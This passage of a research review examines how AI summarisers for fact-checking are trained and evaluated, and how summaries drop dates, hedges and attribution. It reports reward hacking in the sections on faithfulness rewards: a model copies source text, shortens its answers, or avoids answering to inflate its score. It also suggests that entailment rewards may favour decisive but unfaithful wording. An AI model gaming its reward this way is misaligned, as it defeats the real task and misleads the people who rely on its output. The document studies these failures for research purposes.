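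Newer models have scored higher. In *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, GPT-4o reached an F-score of 61.2 on MOCHEG without a trained summariser, but its task was easier because it read the gold text evidence.

### Does a summary that helps a model also help a person?

Chen and colleagues assume that a summary that helps a model judge a claim will also help a person. They use a model as the reader largely for practical reasons. Training needs a score for every summary the system writes, and a person can't score them that quickly. They cite an estimate that checking every aspect of a 200-word claim can take up to four hours. They also argue that entailment is close to fact-checking, since both involve working out what a text implies about a claim. The summaries also worked with Llama 2, which had no part in the reward, and this gives their approach some support.

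The paper describes no experiment in which people used these summaries to judge claims. It lists human scores beside the system's, but those for MOCHEG come from a test by Yao and colleagues that didn't use summaries. For the new dataset, it reports a human score of 65 with retrieved text and pictures, according to the caption, but doesn't explain how the researchers obtained that score.

People rated 60 summaries for fidelity and informativeness on a scale of 1 to 5. They had the source articles beside them and didn't know which system had written each summary. MetaSumPerceiver averaged 3.77 and PRIMERA 3.35. Each rating covered both qualities, so an informative summary with a small error could score as well as a correct but less informative one.

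The reward also never compares the summary with its sources, because its formula includes only the claim, the correct label and the summary. Such training plausibly favours decisive wording over faithful wording, though nobody has tested this on this system. Suppose the newspaper's archive contains a picture from November 2019 that resembles the one in the flood post but is cropped differently. A faithful summary would report a similar picture, and the entailment model might give "refuted" a probability of 0.4. A summary that flatly dated the photograph to 2019 might raise this probability to 0.7, and the reward would rise from 0.10 to 0.55.

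The drift penalty partly counteracts this by keeping the wording close to that of a model trained on human summaries. But it measures how unusual the wording is, not whether the sources support it. The system also isn't given the correct label, so it can't simply write a summary to fit it. This safeguard is weaker when the label can be guessed from the claim's wording, as in the Holmes examples.

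Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their entailment model. It often labels a claim as supported when it has failed to determine how the summary relates to it, which distorts training and results. They suggest using a model that handles uncertainty better, or leaving such cases out. They also warn that the system was trained only on English news, and that irrelevant source documents could lead it to contradict true claims.

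The most direct test of a model as a stand-in for human readers comes from a task other than fact-checking. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 693 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written short social media posts. Each post came with a list of features to look for, written by the open model Qwen 3.6. The researchers trained four versions of Qwen with different signals and assigned each participant to one version.

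| What the training rewarded | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explanations that another language model preferred | 51.0% |
| Correct answers by the model itself | 54.6% |
| Correct answers by a language model playing the reader | 55.1% |
| Correct answers by people, as predicted from real decisions | 63.7% |

For the last version, the researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers over four months. They then used these decisions to train a small model to predict *q*, the probability that a person would answer correctly after reading a given post and explanation. The reward was 1 + ln *q*, with a floor of −5. At *q* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.4, this gives 0.64 and 0.08, close to Chen and colleagues' 0.55 and 0.10. The two formulas differ most for explanations that mislead nearly everyone; at *q* = 0.05, the logarithmic formula gives −2.0, while Chen and colleagues' gives −0.43.

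The language model that played the reader answered 76.4% of the questions correctly, while people answered 51.3% correctly at the same stage. Shu and colleagues suggest that the model could already recognise AI-written text. If so, its answers were little help in identifying useful explanations. Similarly, in fact-checking, a strong model from late 2026 may have learned in training that a claim is false, and would then reach the right verdict even from a poor summary. DeBERTaV3 has less knowledge of this kind, so replacing it with a better model could improve the verdicts but make the reward a worse guide to what people need. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens with evidence summaries, because its explanations pointed to features of the post and contained no outside evidence.

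One way to reduce the problem is to deliberately use a weak model as the reader. *FaithLens (2025)*, a paper on detecting statements that sources don't support, describes rewarding explanations that lead a novice-level model to the right answer.

In *Summarize, Judge, Refine*, Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026) instead train both the summariser and the model that reads its summaries. Their system, built at Meta, detects misleading advertisements. One model summarises the words and pictures of an advertisement and of the web page it links to, and a text-only model uses the summaries to decide whether the advertisement matches the page. The summariser's reward is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if it isn't, again with a penalty for drift. The researchers train the two models in turn for two or three rounds. The F-score for legitimate advertisements was 23.6% higher, in relative terms, than that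 of an untrained model reasoning step by step. But this reward doesn't measure whether the summary describes the advertisement accurately either. Since the two models adapt to each other, they may come to rely on wording that is less useful to a human reader.

### Rewarding faithfulness

*EvidenceRL (2026)* points out that most training methods of this kind reward correct outcomes, not consistency with the evidence. *GRACE (2026)* tests how this choice affects how faithfully models reason over a supplied text. When researchers rewarded a model with 1.7 billion parameters only for its task score, the score rose but the faithfulness of its reasoning fell from 67.7 to 63.6. When they also rewarded each faithful step, faithfulness reached 74.6.

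*MedAgent-R1 (2026)*, which deals with medical questions, goes further by giving a correct answer its accuracy reward only if the retrieved evidence entails the statements made in reaching it. Under a similar rule, a summary that flatly dated the photograph to 2019 would lose its accuracy reward even if it led to the right verdict. However, "faithful" doesn't always mean faithful to the sources. *REFLEX (2025)* describes fact-checking explanations trained to be faithful to the predicted verdict, which may be wrong.

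A model rewarded for faithfulness to its sources can raise its score by copying more sentences from them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied the most obvious such reward, the share of sentences in an answer that the sources support. In one set of human-labelled answers, the sources failed to support 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves, but only 1.9% of those they copied. At these rates, a model that copies 40% of its sentences would score 91.9%. Copying 70% would raise its score to 95.0% without making the sentences it writes itself any more reliable.

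Qwen3.5-9B learned to exploit this gap when it was trained with the simple reward. Its share of copied text rose from 39% to 73%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. Its reward rose to 98.9%, while the share of expected answers it included fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. With a penalty for copying, the model instead declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

Pham and colleagues therefore give credit only to sentences that the model wrote largely in its own words, that the sources support, and that add something to the question. For the flood post, "The photograph shows a bus" would earn no credit because it adds nothing. The method also compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so an empty sentence gets no credit for the good sentences around it. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of self-written sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported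 ones rose by 46%. Human annotators confirmed the improvement for one model, finding 33.2% of its sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after.

These were question-answering tasks, and fact-checkers may want something different. Copying is less of a fault when a verifier has to defend a verdict, since a quoted caption with its date is easy to check. The trained models were also less likely to decline to answer, even when the sources didn't contain the answer. In fact-checking, this would produce confident summaries when the right verdict was "not enough information".

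Vision-language models can learn similar shortcuts. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs (2026)* describes an attempt to reward these models only for answers that were both correct and backed by consistent reasoning. The models learned to follow helpful captions in the training data instead of learning to tell valid reasoning from invalid.

### Rewarding coverage and citations

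A summary can also become more faithful by leaving things out. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, guard against this in summaries of hospital stays. A checking model sorts each statement in a summary into one of three groups: those that the patient's records support (*n*ₛ), those that they contradict (*n*ₓ) and those that they don't address (*n*ᵤ). Leaving aside penalties for repetition and boilerplate, the score is

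*U* = *n*ₛ − 3*n*ₓ − 0.5*n*ᵤ + 0.25 × min(*n*, 12)

where *n* is the total number of statements. Ten supported statements score 12.5. Three supported statements score only 3.75, so brevity alone doesn't pay. Twelve supported statements with three contradicted ones score 12 − 9 + 3 = 6, so padding doesn't pay either. The researchers then trained a model on pairs of better and worse summaries, and accepted a pair only if the two differed by at most six statements.

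As measured by the checking model used to build these pairs, the share of contradicted statements fell from 10.7% to 1.9%. The drop was smaller, from 11.6% to 6.4%, when measured by GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The trained model had probably learned in part to write what its training checker would accept, which is a reason to distrust any result that relies on the training checker alone. Two researchers in the field who compared summaries without knowing which model wrote them still preferred the trained model's for faithfulness in 56 of 100 cases, and the original model's in 18.

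Liu and colleagues measure coverage by counting statements, so a summary of the flood evidence would get the same credit for including the rainfall total as for including the date of the photograph. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization (2025)* has a similar limitation. It rewards summaries of Multi-News articles for covering the main topics of their sources, and a summary can cover the topic of the photograph without giving its date.

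Rewarding a model for its citations makes its summaries easier to check. *DR Tulu (2025)*, which describes a system for writing long research answers, scores each statement on whether the cited passage is relevant and supports it. These scores make up 60% of the citation reward, and the other 40% depends only on whether the citations lead to real passages. An answer could therefore earn that 40% even if the passages don't support its statements. For pictures, *MCite-RL (2026)* rewards a model for marking the exact region that supports its answer. The score is the area shared by the marked region and the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together. A fact-checker could then look straight at the street sign or number plate that a summary relies on.

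*Veri-R1 (2025)* comes closest to rewarding the decisive evidence. It trains a model to verify claims and uses the same kind of ratio to score how well the documents the model selects overlap with a reference set. If the archive page is the only reference document for the flood post, selecting it alone scores 1, selecting all four documents scores ¼, and selecting the other three scores 0. A correct "supported" or "refuted" label earns full credit only if the model has found all the reference evidence, so a lucky guess earns less. People must mark the decisive evidence for every training claim. The method also doesn't reward what a summary keeps from the documents, so a model could select the archive page, earn full marks and still leave out "November 2019".

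## What do summaries leave out or change?

Chen and colleagues print two summaries of a news story in which Donald Trump invites Vladimir Putin to the White House during a phone call. An early version of MetaSumPerceiver generated the longer summary, and a version trained with the conciseness score generated the shorter one. The shorter summary omits the longer one's warning, "While the details are unclear". In the longer summary, White House press chief Sarah Huckabee Sanders confirms "the discussion of" the White House as a potential meeting place. In the shorter one, she confirms the White House itself as a potential meeting place, which sounds closer to an agreement. The shorter summary also calls her only "Sanders", so a reader who doesn't know the name can't tell that the confirmation came from the US government.

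The shorter summary ends with "but no plans have been set", which has no equivalent in the longer one. The model may have invented this, but both models worked from the source articles, so it may equally be a fact that the longer summary left out. Suppose somebody claims that the White House has set a date for Putin's visit. The right verdict would be "not enough information" based on the longer summary and "refuted" based on the shorter one. Without the articles, a verifier cannot tell whether a summary has left out the decisive fact or invented it.

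### What goes missing

The flood summary that left out "November 2019" lost a single decisive detail. A close real-life match appears in EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. Asked whether bird flu was a worry, Microsoft's Copilot answered that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. The statement was presumably true when the BBC published it, just as the flood photograph was genuine when the newspaper printed it. (Pictures lose further details when a system puts them into words.)

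A summary can also leave out contrary evidence. Three of the four flood documents fit the post, so a model that reports what most of its sources agree on will drop the archive page. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing language-model systems tend to smooth over disagreement and over-represent the majority. The paper's system extracts each document's position and combines the positions by an explicit rule, and a language model only writes up the result. Some large models did equally well when they combined the positions themselves, but others didn't. The majority is an especially poor guide for out-of-context images, because any number of pages may confirm that a flood happened while a single old page shows that the photograph is of a different flood.

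When sources disagree, a model may also merge them into an account that none of them gives. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of conflicting historical narratives, gives the example of one source that counts 15,000 casualties and another that counts 1,500. Averaging them would give 8,250, a figure that neither source reports. The study points out that the disagreement is itself a fact worth reporting. Verifiers need to know about it because an unresolved conflict about the decisive point may be the reason to withhold a verdict. Prompting the model to preserve conflict produced summaries that kept more of the disagreement and attributed more of it to its sources. But the same instruction can give a baseless source equal standing with a sound one, so it doesn't replace judging which source to trust.

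### What changes

A summary or paraphrase can drop hedges, the words that mark a statement as uncertain, such as "may" or "appears to". In one example from *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a radiology report offers lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, but the paraphrase by Qwen3, a small open model, states that the disease is the cause. Hedges in speech may be particularly easy to lose. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that condensing the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos mainly removed conversational hesitation, and that formal hedges survived better. If an eyewitness says "I think that's Market Street, but don't quote me", the summary may give the location without the doubt.

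Summaries also omit or misstate who said something. Copilot told Czech Radio's testers, as fact, that NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". The source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. In another answer from the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with a remark by his economy minister, although the cited article named the right speaker. A verifier can't weigh a statement about the flood photograph without knowing whether it comes from the newspaper or the person who posted the picture.

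Summaries can also treat copies as independent confirmation. If five websites repeat the caption "Market Street this morning", a summary might report that five outlets place the photograph there, when all five rely on one post. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) describes a test of this with false claims about invented people, so that the models had no prior knowledge of them. Two locally run models accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, even with a note explaining that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account, but a real system would have to detect the shared source without being given such a note.

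Models also make this mistake when the documents aren't literal copies. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that models give too much credit to several medical papers about the same clinical trial, even when they can recognise that the papers share a trial. The problem may be worse in a pipeline, because a summary that drops agency credits and publication dates removes the clues that would expose the copying.

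Finally, a summary can add something that no source contains. The broadcasters' study found invented and altered quotations. For instance, Perplexity quoted a British union leader as saying that her members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", when the BBC had quoted her as saying that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The meaning is similar, but a fact-checker who published Perplexity's version in quotation marks would have to correct it.

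A summary can also add a claim by treating missing information as evidence. Perplexity found nothing from a Georgian broadcaster on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. A fact-checking system could make the same mistake with a picture. If a reverse image search finds no earlier copy of the flood photograph, the accurate summary is that the search found none. Calling the photograph new would wrongly count the failed search as support for the post.

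Summaries sometimes add statements that are true but that the source doesn't support. *HALoGEN* (2025), a set of tests for invented content, counts these as errors too. This strict standard suits a verifier, who can't cite a source for a fact that came from the model's memory.

### How often this happens

The broadcasters' study covers 18 countries and 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June of that year. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations.

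Gemini raised the overall rate, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other assistants. It often credited a broadcaster without linking to it, possibly because the testers had asked each assistant to use that broadcaster's material. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37%, even though the earlier round had used paid versions of most of the assistants. These figures are for answers to questions, so they include errors in search as well as in summarising.

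Measurements from 2026 are mixed. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive questions. The recurring faults were outdated facts and missing caveats, such as presenting a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots, reports much worse results, with flaws in 90% of answers about the US midterm elections. But an answer could count as flawed for political slant or for citing a state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error.

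The format seems to matter too. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, August 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories, while the AI summaries above search results, which are closer to what a hurried verifier reads, did worse.

Studies that give the model a fixed text isolate the summarising step. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries drew broader conclusions than the originals, for example by turning a result about the patients in one trial into a statement about patients in general. When simply asked for a summary in March 2025, ChatGPT-4o broadened the conclusions of 48 of 100 medical abstracts,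 DeepSeek 29 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 14. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies raised the count to 61 for ChatGPT-4o and 67 for DeepSeek, but lowered it to 8 for Claude. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in those experts had written for a medical journal's digest.

These rates need careful reading because a change of tense was enough to count as overgeneralisation. In the breakdown Peters and Chin-Yee publish for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries in every condition equals the number that changed from the past tense to the present. Changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" will rarely mislead a doctor. With pictures, though, the past tense can remind readers that a scene may not be current. If a summary changes "a bus stood in flood water" to "a bus stands in flood water",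 readers are less likely to ask when it happened.

Belem and colleagues measured how newer models change how certain findings sound. Each model rewrote 397 single-sentence scientific findings as news, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version sounded more certain. The table gives the results for the largest model they tested from each of three companies. The last column is the difference between the other two.

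| Model | Certainty changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.1% | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.7% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.5% | 49.9% | 19.6% |

Most models in the study raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 did the reverse. News style explains part of the distortion, since journalists also tend to drop hedges. Still, the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of the human-written news versions. When five smaller models worked from whole academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of the claims changed in certainty, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Nobody has checked the whole-document method against human judgements to the same standard.

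Telling the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty helped only partly, cutting the average rate for news from 64.3% to 41.9%. It also roughly balanced increases and decreases, but individual summaries could still shift in either direction. Repeated rewriting can increase these changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, although for scientific findings most of the change came with the first rewrite. This is a concern for systems like VILLAIN, which turn documents into reports and the reports into answers before choosing a verdict.

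The available counts of invented content in multi-document summaries come from older models. Newer models probably invent less, but these counts don't show how much less. *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) estimated 0.84 hallucinations per GPT-4 summary of several academic papers and 1.55 per Claude 2 summary. When the models corrected their own summaries from a list of detected errors, the numbers fell to 0.46 and 0.95. *From Single to Multi* (2024) reports that up to 75% of the content in some multi-document summaries was hallucinated. When researchers requested a summary of a subtopic that the documents didn't cover, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one anyway in 79% of cases. This result is more relevant to fact-checking, because a pipeline makes the same kind of request whenever it asks a model when a photograph was taken and the search has found no date.

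### Measuring faithfulness

Researchers check whether a summary is faithful to its source in three main ways. An entailment check splits the summary into statements, uses a model to test whether the source supports each one, and reports the share that pass. A question-based check generates questions from the summary, answers them from the source, and looks for mismatches between those answers and the summary. Human annotators can do either check, and can also judge tone, which is hard to reduce to a single statement.

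Any of these methods would give the flood summary 4/4 because the documents support all four of its statements. The summary also gives a misleading impression of when the newspaper published the picture, but the methods would miss this because they check only explicit statements.

More specific measures catch some of what a general score misses. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tracks each uncertain diagnosis in a patient's notes and records whether the summary keeps, weakens, removes or adds to that uncertainty. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a list of specific questions, such as whether the summary presents one study's claim as a broader consensus. Human judgment is an unreliable standard for such fine distinctions. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance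 and 1 is perfect. The model judge matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did.

### Why coverage is harder to measure

Researchers can turn the same methods around to measure coverage. They list the facts in the source and check whether the summary contains each one, or write questions from the source and try to answer them from the summary. A simple score is

coverage = Σ *w*ᵢ*c*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

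where *c*ᵢ is 1 if the summary keeps fact *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *w*ᵢ is how much that fact matters. Say the flood documents contain five facts, the four in the summary and the date of the photograph. With equal weights, coverage is 4/5, or 0.8, which looks good. If only the date matters, it is 0. And if the claim had been that the council closed Market Street, the date would matter little and the same summary would be fine.

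Setting the weights is difficult because a checker must already know what the summary should have included. *OmitEHR* (2026), which deals with summaries of hospital stays, judges separately how much a sentence matters and whether the summary contains it. One model learns from clinicians' past summaries how likely a clinician would be to include a given sentence, and a separate step grades whether the new summary contains it. Hospitals have many past summaries of the same kind to learn from. Published fact-checks also show what evidence settled earlier claims, but the next claim may depend on a kind of fact that seldom mattered before.

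Current tools struggle to detect omissions even when told which fact to look for. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested methods on 80 pairs of summaries that differed in whether they included one chosen fact. Each method's score was how often it would rank a summary with the omission as more suspect than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. An entailment model that knew which fact to look for scored 0.640. A 14-billion-parameter model that read the source and the summary, and gave eight opinions on whether anything was missing, scored 0.552. Both are small, dated models, and a strong one from late 2026 could probably tell whether a summary includes a named fact, but knowing which fact to name would still be harder.

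Their own method edits the source instead of searching the summary. For the flood post, it would change the archive page's date from 2019 to, say, 2021, and measure how probable a language model finds the unchanged summary before and after:

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

*S* is the summary, *X* the original source, *X*′ the edited one, and ℓ the average log-probability of the summary's words. A summary that includes "November 2019" fits the edited source less well, so Δ is large. One that leaves out the date fits both sources about equally, so Δ is close to zero. With Δ averaged over several edits, the method scored 0.764 to 0.825 with four open models. But part of the signal came from wording. When Karkehabadi and colleagues tested single edits and subtracted the effect of harmless rephrasing, the scores dropped to between 0.591 and 0.624. A person also has to choose which fact to test,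 so the method can only check for omissions that someone already suspects.

### Don't people miss things in full documents too?

Summaries lose details. Few verifiers have hours to spend on one claim, though, so they skim the full documents and miss details that way too. Many people don't open the sources at all. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Without a summary, the rest would probably guess from the post itself. It is therefore fairer to compare summaries with what people actually get from full documents, as experiments with crowd workers have done, than with a perfect reading of everything.

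Someone who skims the newspaper's page knows that they skipped parts of it and can go back, while the reader of a summary has no sign that a date is missing. People who skim also miss different things. If ten crowd workers each have an even chance of overlooking the date on the archive page, about five will still see it, but none will if they all read the same summary without the date.

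## Does evidence from pictures help, and what is lost when it is put into words?

In fact-checking, a picture can be part of the claim, like the one in the flood post, or evidence for checking it. For that post, the pictures that can serve as evidence include the copy in the newspaper's archive, and could include a recent photograph of Market Street that shows whether the shopfronts match. Some studies test whether the claim's picture helps, and others test whether pictures used as evidence help. This difference explains much of their apparent disagreement.

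In either role, the verifier often receives a picture only as text. Evidence summaries are text, and even VILLAIN, which won the FEVER-9 task, uses only text evidence in its verdict step.

### What a description leaves out

"A bus stands in brown water up to its windows" describes the flood photograph accurately, but it would fit many others. Fact-checkers need the details that set this one apart. *"Image, Tell me your story!" Predicting the original meta-context of visual misinformation* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) lists five questions that fact-checkers ask about a picture: whether it has appeared before, who made it, when, where and why. In one of the paper's examples, a post claimed to show an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021, but the photograph showed a US plane in the Philippines in 2013.

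To answer such questions, fact-checkers look for landmarks, road signs and clothing, and may also consult street-level imagery and old weather records. In the flood photograph, a shop sign might belong to a business that closed in 2021, or the direction of a shadow might suggest late afternoon when the post says "this morning". A tight crop might have removed the newspaper's credit. A model writing a general description will probably skip these details because they don't seem important until somebody asks about the date.

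A description can also replace an observation with a conclusion. If the only visible letters on a street sign are "MARK", a model may write that the photograph shows Market Street. The verifier then can't tell how much of the location is a guess.

The picture itself usually doesn't show when it first appeared. Cameras store the date of a photograph in the image file, but most social media platforms remove it when somebody uploads the picture, so the date has to come from other pages that used the same picture. An earlier copy gives the latest possible date for the photograph, though not the exact day, and that is enough to refute the flood post. To be useful, a summary therefore has to identify the page that had the copy and give the date that page appeared.

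Finally, a verifier with only text can't compare two pictures. Reverse image searches return partial matches, and two photographs of buses in different floods could have the same description. With both pictures side by side, a person could check within seconds whether the reflections in the water and the passengers at the windows are the same. With only the summary "the same photograph appeared in 2019", the verifier has to trust the system's matching.

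### How well current models read pictures

The best models of late 2026 read most simple pictures correctly, but not consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, some with pictures. In one picture question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeated try and every close variant of a question.

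Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. This share depends partly on how many questions involved pictures, so it isn't an error rate. A more informative result is that extra reasoning time helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. A model that has misread a sign may reason for longer without correcting the mistake.

Models score much lower on a harder test, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each of its 2,876 picture questions was included only if three people had answered it correctly. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, with at least one correct answer in three tries on 65.6% of the questions, but it scored only 27.5% on counting. Qwen-3.8-Max scored highest on reading text in pictures, which matters for shop signs and number plates, with 62.7%. Because Su and colleagues removed the questions that models found easy, these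 scores don't show how often a model would misread an ordinary news photograph. They also tested no models from Anthropic or Google.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorts 8,573 failed answers to questions about intuitive visual reasoning by cause. The most common cause was missing a decisive visual cue (21%), followed by misidentifying an object, a person or somebody's role (20%). When five or more models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. Asking a second model to describe the flood photograph may therefore be a poor check on the first, since both may overlook the same sign.

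A checked description can still be more useful than a picture. *Lost in Perception* (2026) describes tests with physics and geometry problems in which models misread a diagram and then failed problems that they could solve from the text alone. Many of these failures disappeared when the models received a verified caption. The tests suggest that adding a picture can make an answer worse, although they didn't include the strongest commercial models, and a diagram is easier to describe completely than a street scene.

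### Do pictures improve the verdict?

Removing a picture that is part of a claim makes the claim considerably harder to classify correctly. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, Sharma and Patil (2026) trained 675 classifiers on three sets of image-text pairs and then took away either the words or the picture. Precision (the share of a classifier's labels that are correct, averaged over the labels) fell by 13.4 percentage points without the picture and by 4.8 without the words. The largest loss, 21.7 points, came on a set of AI-generated news, where the picture may reveal how it was made. These classifiers don't search for evidence, so they may have learned what false posts tend to look like without checking anything about the event.

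A picture can also lead to useful text. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CMIE*, asked GPT-4o whether news photographs belonged with their captions. It was right 83% of the time with no outside evidence and 85% when it also saw the titles of web pages where the photograph had appeared. With the titles, it caught more of the mismatched pairs (86%, up from 76%) but accepted fewer of the genuine ones (83%, down from 89%), so much of the effect was a greater tendency to call any pair mismatched.

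Li and colleagues got better results from the same titles by changing how the model used them. Their system first looks for a reason the picture and caption might belong together, then scores each title by its relevance to that connection. When the system also had a list of people and things recognised in the picture, its accuracy reached 91%, compared with 88% for SNIFFER, a model trained specifically for this task. The model did not need to look at a second picture.

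Whether pictures help as evidence is more doubtful. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* cites several earlier systems whose builders reported gains from adding pictures, and tests whether those gains are general. The claims come from MOCHEG and are text only. Four models judged them from the gold text evidence alone, then with a gold picture added, and then with a picture retrieved by a search. In the last column of the table, accuracy is the share of claims for which at least one input led to the correct verdict.

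| Model | Text only | With gold picture | With retrieved picture | Best input for each claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 50.9% | 50.6% | 49.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 49.6% | 46.2% | 41.2% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 63.0% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.7% | 62.0% | 59.6% | 69.2% |

Every model did worse with a picture, and worse still with a retrieved one, but the losses from gold pictures were small except for Llama. On a separate set of 1,490 claims, adding a picture corrected GPT-4o's verdict 51 times and spoiled it 61 times. If pictures were equally likely to correct or spoil a verdict, a split at least this uneven would occur about 40% of the time, so the GPT-4o results are as consistent with no overall effect as with harm. The evidence of harm is stronger for pictures from a poor search, which lowered Llama's score by 8.4 points and Gemini's by 3.1.

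The last column is an upper limit that no real system is likely to reach, because calculating it requires knowing the correct answer. For the same reason, it would rise even if pictures changed the verdicts at random.

To find out when pictures help, two annotators examined the 112 cases in which the picture changed whether GPT-4o was right. They judged 80 of the pictures unnecessary because they repeated the text or had little to do with the claim. One picture they judged necessary was a still from *The Simpsons*, for a claim that Mayor Quimby announces the cancellation of a trip to the Bahamas while he is there. The text evidence was about a real mayor of Austin, Texas, who travelled to Mexico during the pandemic, so only the still could settle the claim.

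AMuFC, the system proposed in the same paper, uses two small models. The Analyzer, a version of Llama 3.2 trained to imitate GPT-4o's assessments, reads the claim and the evidence and writes a short analysis of whether the verdict requires the picture. The Verifier, a version of Qwen2-VL, reads the same material and this analysis, then chooses a label. Adding the Analyzer raised accuracy from 56.3% to 61.2% with gold evidence and from 47.7% to 54.6% with retrieved evidence. It also raised the number of claims correctly labelled "not enough information" from 220 to 312.

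It is less clear that the improvement came from deciding when to use pictures. If it did, discarding the pictures that the Analyzer classified as unnecessary should have captured most of the gain, but this gave only 57.4% and 49.2%. The written analysis seems to help in some other way, perhaps by giving the Verifier a second model's reasoning about the claim. The whole system also scored below GPT-4o given only the text, although GPT-4o is a much stronger model than either the Analyzer or the Verifier.

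The fourth-placed system in the FEVER-9 task, listed earlier as XxP, used pictures to search but relied on text evidence for its verdicts. In *Selective Multimodal Retrieval for Automated Verification of Image–Text Claims*, Tsoneva, Feig and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, write three to five questions about each claim, at least one of them about the picture. For a picture question, the system averaged the embeddings of the picture and the question, then searched for passages with embeddings similar to that average. The model then chose a verdict based on the claim, its picture and the passages.

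This system scored more than twice as high as the baseline, which shows that a system can do well with text evidence. It doesn't show that retrieved pictures would have added nothing, because Tsoneva and colleagues didn't test a version that used them for the verdict. They also note that the task mainly rewards reasoning from text. ADA-AGGR, which kept retrieved pictures, finished well ahead of XxP, but it also used a much stronger model.

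These results are easier to reconcile for out-of-context images than for claims in general. The archive's copy of the flood photograph is useful because it matches the picture in the post and has a date beside it. The system needs the picture to find the page and confirm the match, and the text to get the date. A decorative photograph of a different flood would only make this harder.

### Recovering a picture's history

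Tonglet and colleagues tested how well software could answer their five questions. Their dataset, 5Pils, contains 1,676 pictures that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated. The system ran a Google reverse image search, selected up to three of the pages it found, and gave them to a model with or without the picture. The search found a readable page with an earlier copy for only 66.2% of the pictures known to have one. For the rest, a human fact-checker would have tried other search engines or keywords.

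The models of the time did badly even with the pages. The best result for the exact date was 7.6%, rising to 19.8% when only the year had to be right. A second measure gave partial credit for near misses. For a picture with one date, the score is

Δ = 1 / (1 + *d*)

where *d* is the error in years. Dating the flood photograph to November 2018 instead of November 2019 would score ½. The best average was 0.39, which Tonglet and colleagues describe as an average error of a year and a half. The true average error is probably larger, because a few very large errors hardly lower the average of a score like this.

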